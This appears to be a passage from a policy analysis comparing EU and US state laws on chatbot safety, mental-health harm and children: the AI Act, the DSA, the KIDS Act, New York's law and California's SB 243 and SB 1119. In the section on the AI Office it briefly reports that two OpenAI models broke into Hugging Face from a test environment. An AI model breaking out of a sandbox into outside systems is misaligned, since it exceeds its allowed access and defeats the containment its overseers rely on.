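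Children may also get round the checks, as many Australian teenagers have done with their country's social media ban. The KIDS Act partly addresses this by treating users as minors until the company has established that they are adults, so typing a false birthday should not be enough. The drawback is that the rules also affect adults and, as the lawyer Peter Caddock points out in Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026), companies that never aimed their products at children.

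The last objection is that children could lose tools that help them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an ITIF report on American bills, Ambrose (2026) argues against extending age verification and blanket bans from social media to chatbots, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. In the French survey, 89% of teenagers familiar with generative AI named at least one benefit. The KIDS Act avoids the strongest form of this objection because it would not bar children from chatbots. But a company could still exclude minors if that were cheaper than redesigning its product for them.

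Parental controls also have a weakness, because parents who don't know their child uses AI have no reason to change the settings. In the same survey, 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their child use it. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

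## The EU AI Act and American state laws as other routes

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are still proposals, but two other sets of rules already apply to chatbots. The EU's AI Act regulates both chatbots and the models they run on, and several American states have passed laws on how chatbots must respond to people in crisis. California's newest law, signed in September 2026, will also require independent audits of chatbots that children use.

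### Duties on the developer of a model

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which is a product that uses a model. Its heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of how many people use it. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

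In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That would include a propaganda campaign, but not a chatbot that gradually comes to affirm one man's despair, because nobody is pursuing a strategy.

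Mental health falls under a more general step, in which the developer considers what other systemic risks its model could pose. These may include risks to public mental health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act run by the Future of Life Institute. The developer has to consider such risks but may conclude that its model poses none. The DSA gives companies less discretion, because Article 34 lists harm to well-being among the risks that every assessment must cover.

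The duty to report incidents, which has no equivalent in the DSA's yearly cycle, could be more useful. Under the Code, a serious incident includes "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)" if the model directly or indirectly led to it, or if the developer has good reason to suspect that it did. The developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain what it has done in response. The Code allows 10 days for a first report after a death and 15 days after other serious harm to health.

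But a developer can report only what it knows about. Although OpenAI can detect signs of suicidal intent in a conversation, it would usually learn of a death from a family, a lawyer or a journalist. If it waited until someone sued, the AI Office would learn little from its report that the press had not already covered.

### What the app's maker adds

The maker of a companion app may rent its model from a larger developer, then add a persona, a memory and notifications. Suppose the developer tests the model with neutral instructions and finds that it responds well to lonely users. The app's maker then instructs the model to play a jealous girlfriend, stores everything the user confides and messages him whenever he stays away for a day. The developer never tested that combination, and its incident duty applies only to harm that can be attributed to the model rather than the app, so each company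 could blame the other.

Writing a persona does not give the app's maker the duties of a model developer. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Few companion apps would use nearly that much.

The AI Act imposes some duties on the app itself. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the Commission's guidelines, people who are distressed or becoming attached may need further reminders after the first notice. An app that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification will also have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but only from August 2028. An app that its maker promotes for "well-being" can avoid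 that category, although, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, managing depression and supporting well-being can look much the same in practice.

Rules for models still have a great advantage because one correction can improve hundreds of apps, including those far too small for the DSA's risk audits. Tests by Moore and colleagues showed that the choice of model matters. But an app's maker can use a paragraph of instructions to add the relationship-seeking manner that increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A regulator who tested only the model or only the app would miss part of the risk.

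### Recital 118 and the overlap with the DSA

OpenAI makes both the model and the product, so both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to it. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. When a very large platform or search engine embeds a model, the DSA's risk framework applies to that model, and the corresponding duties under the AI Act are "presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

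This could leave ordinary conversation unassessed. OpenAI might say that its DSA assessment covers ChatGPT only when it searches the web, and then rely on the same assessment to satisfy the AI Act. Neither law's risk assessment would then cover the night that the man in Ghent spent talking to ChatGPT.

OpenAI would have a weak case if it argued both that the DSA does not cover conversation and that the presumption still applies, because the presumption should not extend to risks "not covered" by the DSA. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, which use them outside ChatGPT, so it needs an AI Act assessment in any case. But the presumption appears only in a recital, and no court has ruled on it. The Commission could close the gap by telling OpenAI in advance that one of the two assessments has to cover ordinary conversation.

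### The limits of the ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some systems, whatever their size. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers those that exploit someone's vulnerability because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than under the DSA.

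The second ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, or nudges them towards harmful behaviour. Under the same guidelines, providers of general-purpose systems are responsible for not releasing products reasonably likely to behave in prohibited ways.

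The man in Ghent would still have trouble using Article 5. He is an adult with no disability, and although he recently lost his job, the Act's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of a minority. Sycophancy also fits poorly under the ban on manipulative techniques, because a developer can produce it unintentionally. A companion app that its maker had programmed to threaten self-harm whenever a user tried to leave would be a much clearer case. Article 5 is better suited to such extreme designs than to the ordinary ones that cause most of the harm clinicians worry about.

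### The AI Office's first months

The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

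The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers and covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The safety questions could include mental health, but the public accounts do not mention it.

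AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, have alarmed officials. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Commission learned of a break-in at another company from a blog post, incident reports are even less likely to alert it to a teenager's slow decline in mental health.

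### Crisis protocols in California and New York

American states have mostly focused on protecting individual users in danger. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states in 2026, and 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors. The focus on minors is partly political, because a White House order discourages states from regulating AI but makes an exception for child safety. The commission also found documented harm to adults and recommended rules to protect all users from extreme harms.

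New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers AI companions designed to simulate a sustained relationship, for example by remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about feelings. The provider must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring those users to crisis services. It must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users have no right to sue under the law.

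California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It requires a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. It protects adults too, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Its definition is also broader than New York's. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. This breadth is consistent with JCOTS's view that there is no point in separating companion chatbots from others that people use for companionship.

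From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of times they referred users to crisis services. This number is similar to the helpline count, which would be of little use to the European Commission, because a rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean that the chatbot had become better at noticing danger, that it had more users, or that more of them were in danger.

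### California's child safety audits

California's second law, SB 1119, is much closer to the DSA. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and had the support of OpenAI, which his parents are suing, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that let people under 18 use their chatbots.

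GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to assess risks before releasing a new chatbot or substantially modifying an existing one. The assessment must cover a list of harms, including severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable. The company must name the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and if it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

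Adam's Law also sets fixed rules. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, send push notifications, or talk for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has some exceptions, including one for information needed to keep the child safe. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or flattering a child excessively. These rules would cover several of the designs that the proposed EU KIDS Act describes more vaguely.

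An independent auditor then checks compliance. This is the closest parallel to the DSA's audits, though the two differ in important ways:

| | DSA audit | California child safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Users it concerns | Everyone in the EU | People under 18 |
| How often | Every year | Every two years, and before a major update that increases the risk to children |
| First audit of ChatGPT | Around the start of 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
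| What the auditor can see | Data, premises and answers from staff | Documents reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Result | A positive or negative opinion | A description of policies, safeguards and any serious departures from the law |
| What the public sees | The report, with some passages removed | A high-level summary |
| Who is exempt | Services that the Commission has not designated | Companies with revenue below $500 million, until 2032 |

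The auditor must report whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that meet the law's requirements. The report must also document how the company tested whether its safeguards work. This is useful because a company that ran no such tests would have nothing to document. But the auditor does not have to repeat the tests or find out what happened to any child. An auditor who sees only documents could struggle to notice suicidal users whom the company's detector missed.

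Legislators weakened the audits as the bill progressed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) describes an earlier version that required audits every year and a yearly public report on the results from the attorney general. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) warned that this report would bring major annual costs. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a summary of each audit, can demand the full report only "for cause", and must keep it confidential. Researchers and parents will therefore see much less than the DSA makes public. This is a pity because outsiders found many of the faults in the European audits by reading them.

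Another new law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of auditors, which the state must set up by 1 January 2029, and rules on independence. Auditors who break the rules can lose their place on the register. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only stops them from seeking one during the audit. Adam's Law has a stricter audit section, which requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury, but that section applies only if AB 1405 fails to take effect by January 2027. The governor has signed AB 1405, so the stricter section will probably never apply.

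The revenue exemption creates a problem similar to the DSA's threshold. Most companion apps probably earn far less than $500 million a year, so they would be exempt from audits until 2032. But unlike small apps under the DSA, they would still have to assess their risks and follow the rules on memory, time limits and behaviour.

OpenAI might be able to use one audit for both the EU and California, because California accepts an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar. A European audit that covered only web searches would not qualify. OpenAI therefore has a practical reason to let its DSA auditor examine ordinary conversations, especially children's.

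### What an injured user gains

| | DSA | AI Act's rules for models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Designated platforms and search engines | Developers of the most capable models | Makers of chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Makers of AI companions |
| What is checked | Systemic risks and safeguards | The model's risks, and serious incidents | Crisis protocols, plus risks and design where children are users | Crisis protocols and reminders |
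| Who checks | An auditor and the Commission | The developer and the AI Office | Public prosecutors, plus an auditor at large companies | The attorney general |
| When it applies | ChatGPT from January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Crisis rules since January 2026, most child rules from July 2027 | Since November 2025 |
| What an injured user can do | Complain, or seek compensation for a proven breach | Complain | Sue | Complain to the attorney general |

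California offers injured users the most legal recourse. Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages and legal costs, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The child can sue over a missing crisis protocol or a chatbot that discouraged breaks, but not over a poor risk assessment or a late audit. Public prosecutors can act on those failures. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

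The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon matter more to injured users in Europe than either the DSA or the AI Act. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so European families would not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product, a question still unresolved in California. They would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm, though courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts in very technical cases. A good DSA audit could help them by showing that the company knew about a fault.

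### Whether products have changed

There is little public evidence that any of these laws has made a chatbot safer. About two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But SB 243 did not require this, and the company was already facing lawsuits from several families. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company and before either state's law took effect. The lawsuits could explain both changes at least as well as the legislation could.

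In 2023, California and other states sued Meta, alleging that it had deliberately designed social media features to addict children. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The lawsuit took about three years, but it ended with money and promises that the European Commission has not yet obtained in its own case against Meta.

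McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are working to have state laws worded so that they exempt some key products. A law's definition of a chatbot matters more than the wording of any safeguard, because a company whose chatbot falls outside the definition does not have to adopt the safeguards. A definition based on what a chatbot can do, like California's, is harder to avoid than one based on how its maker describes it.
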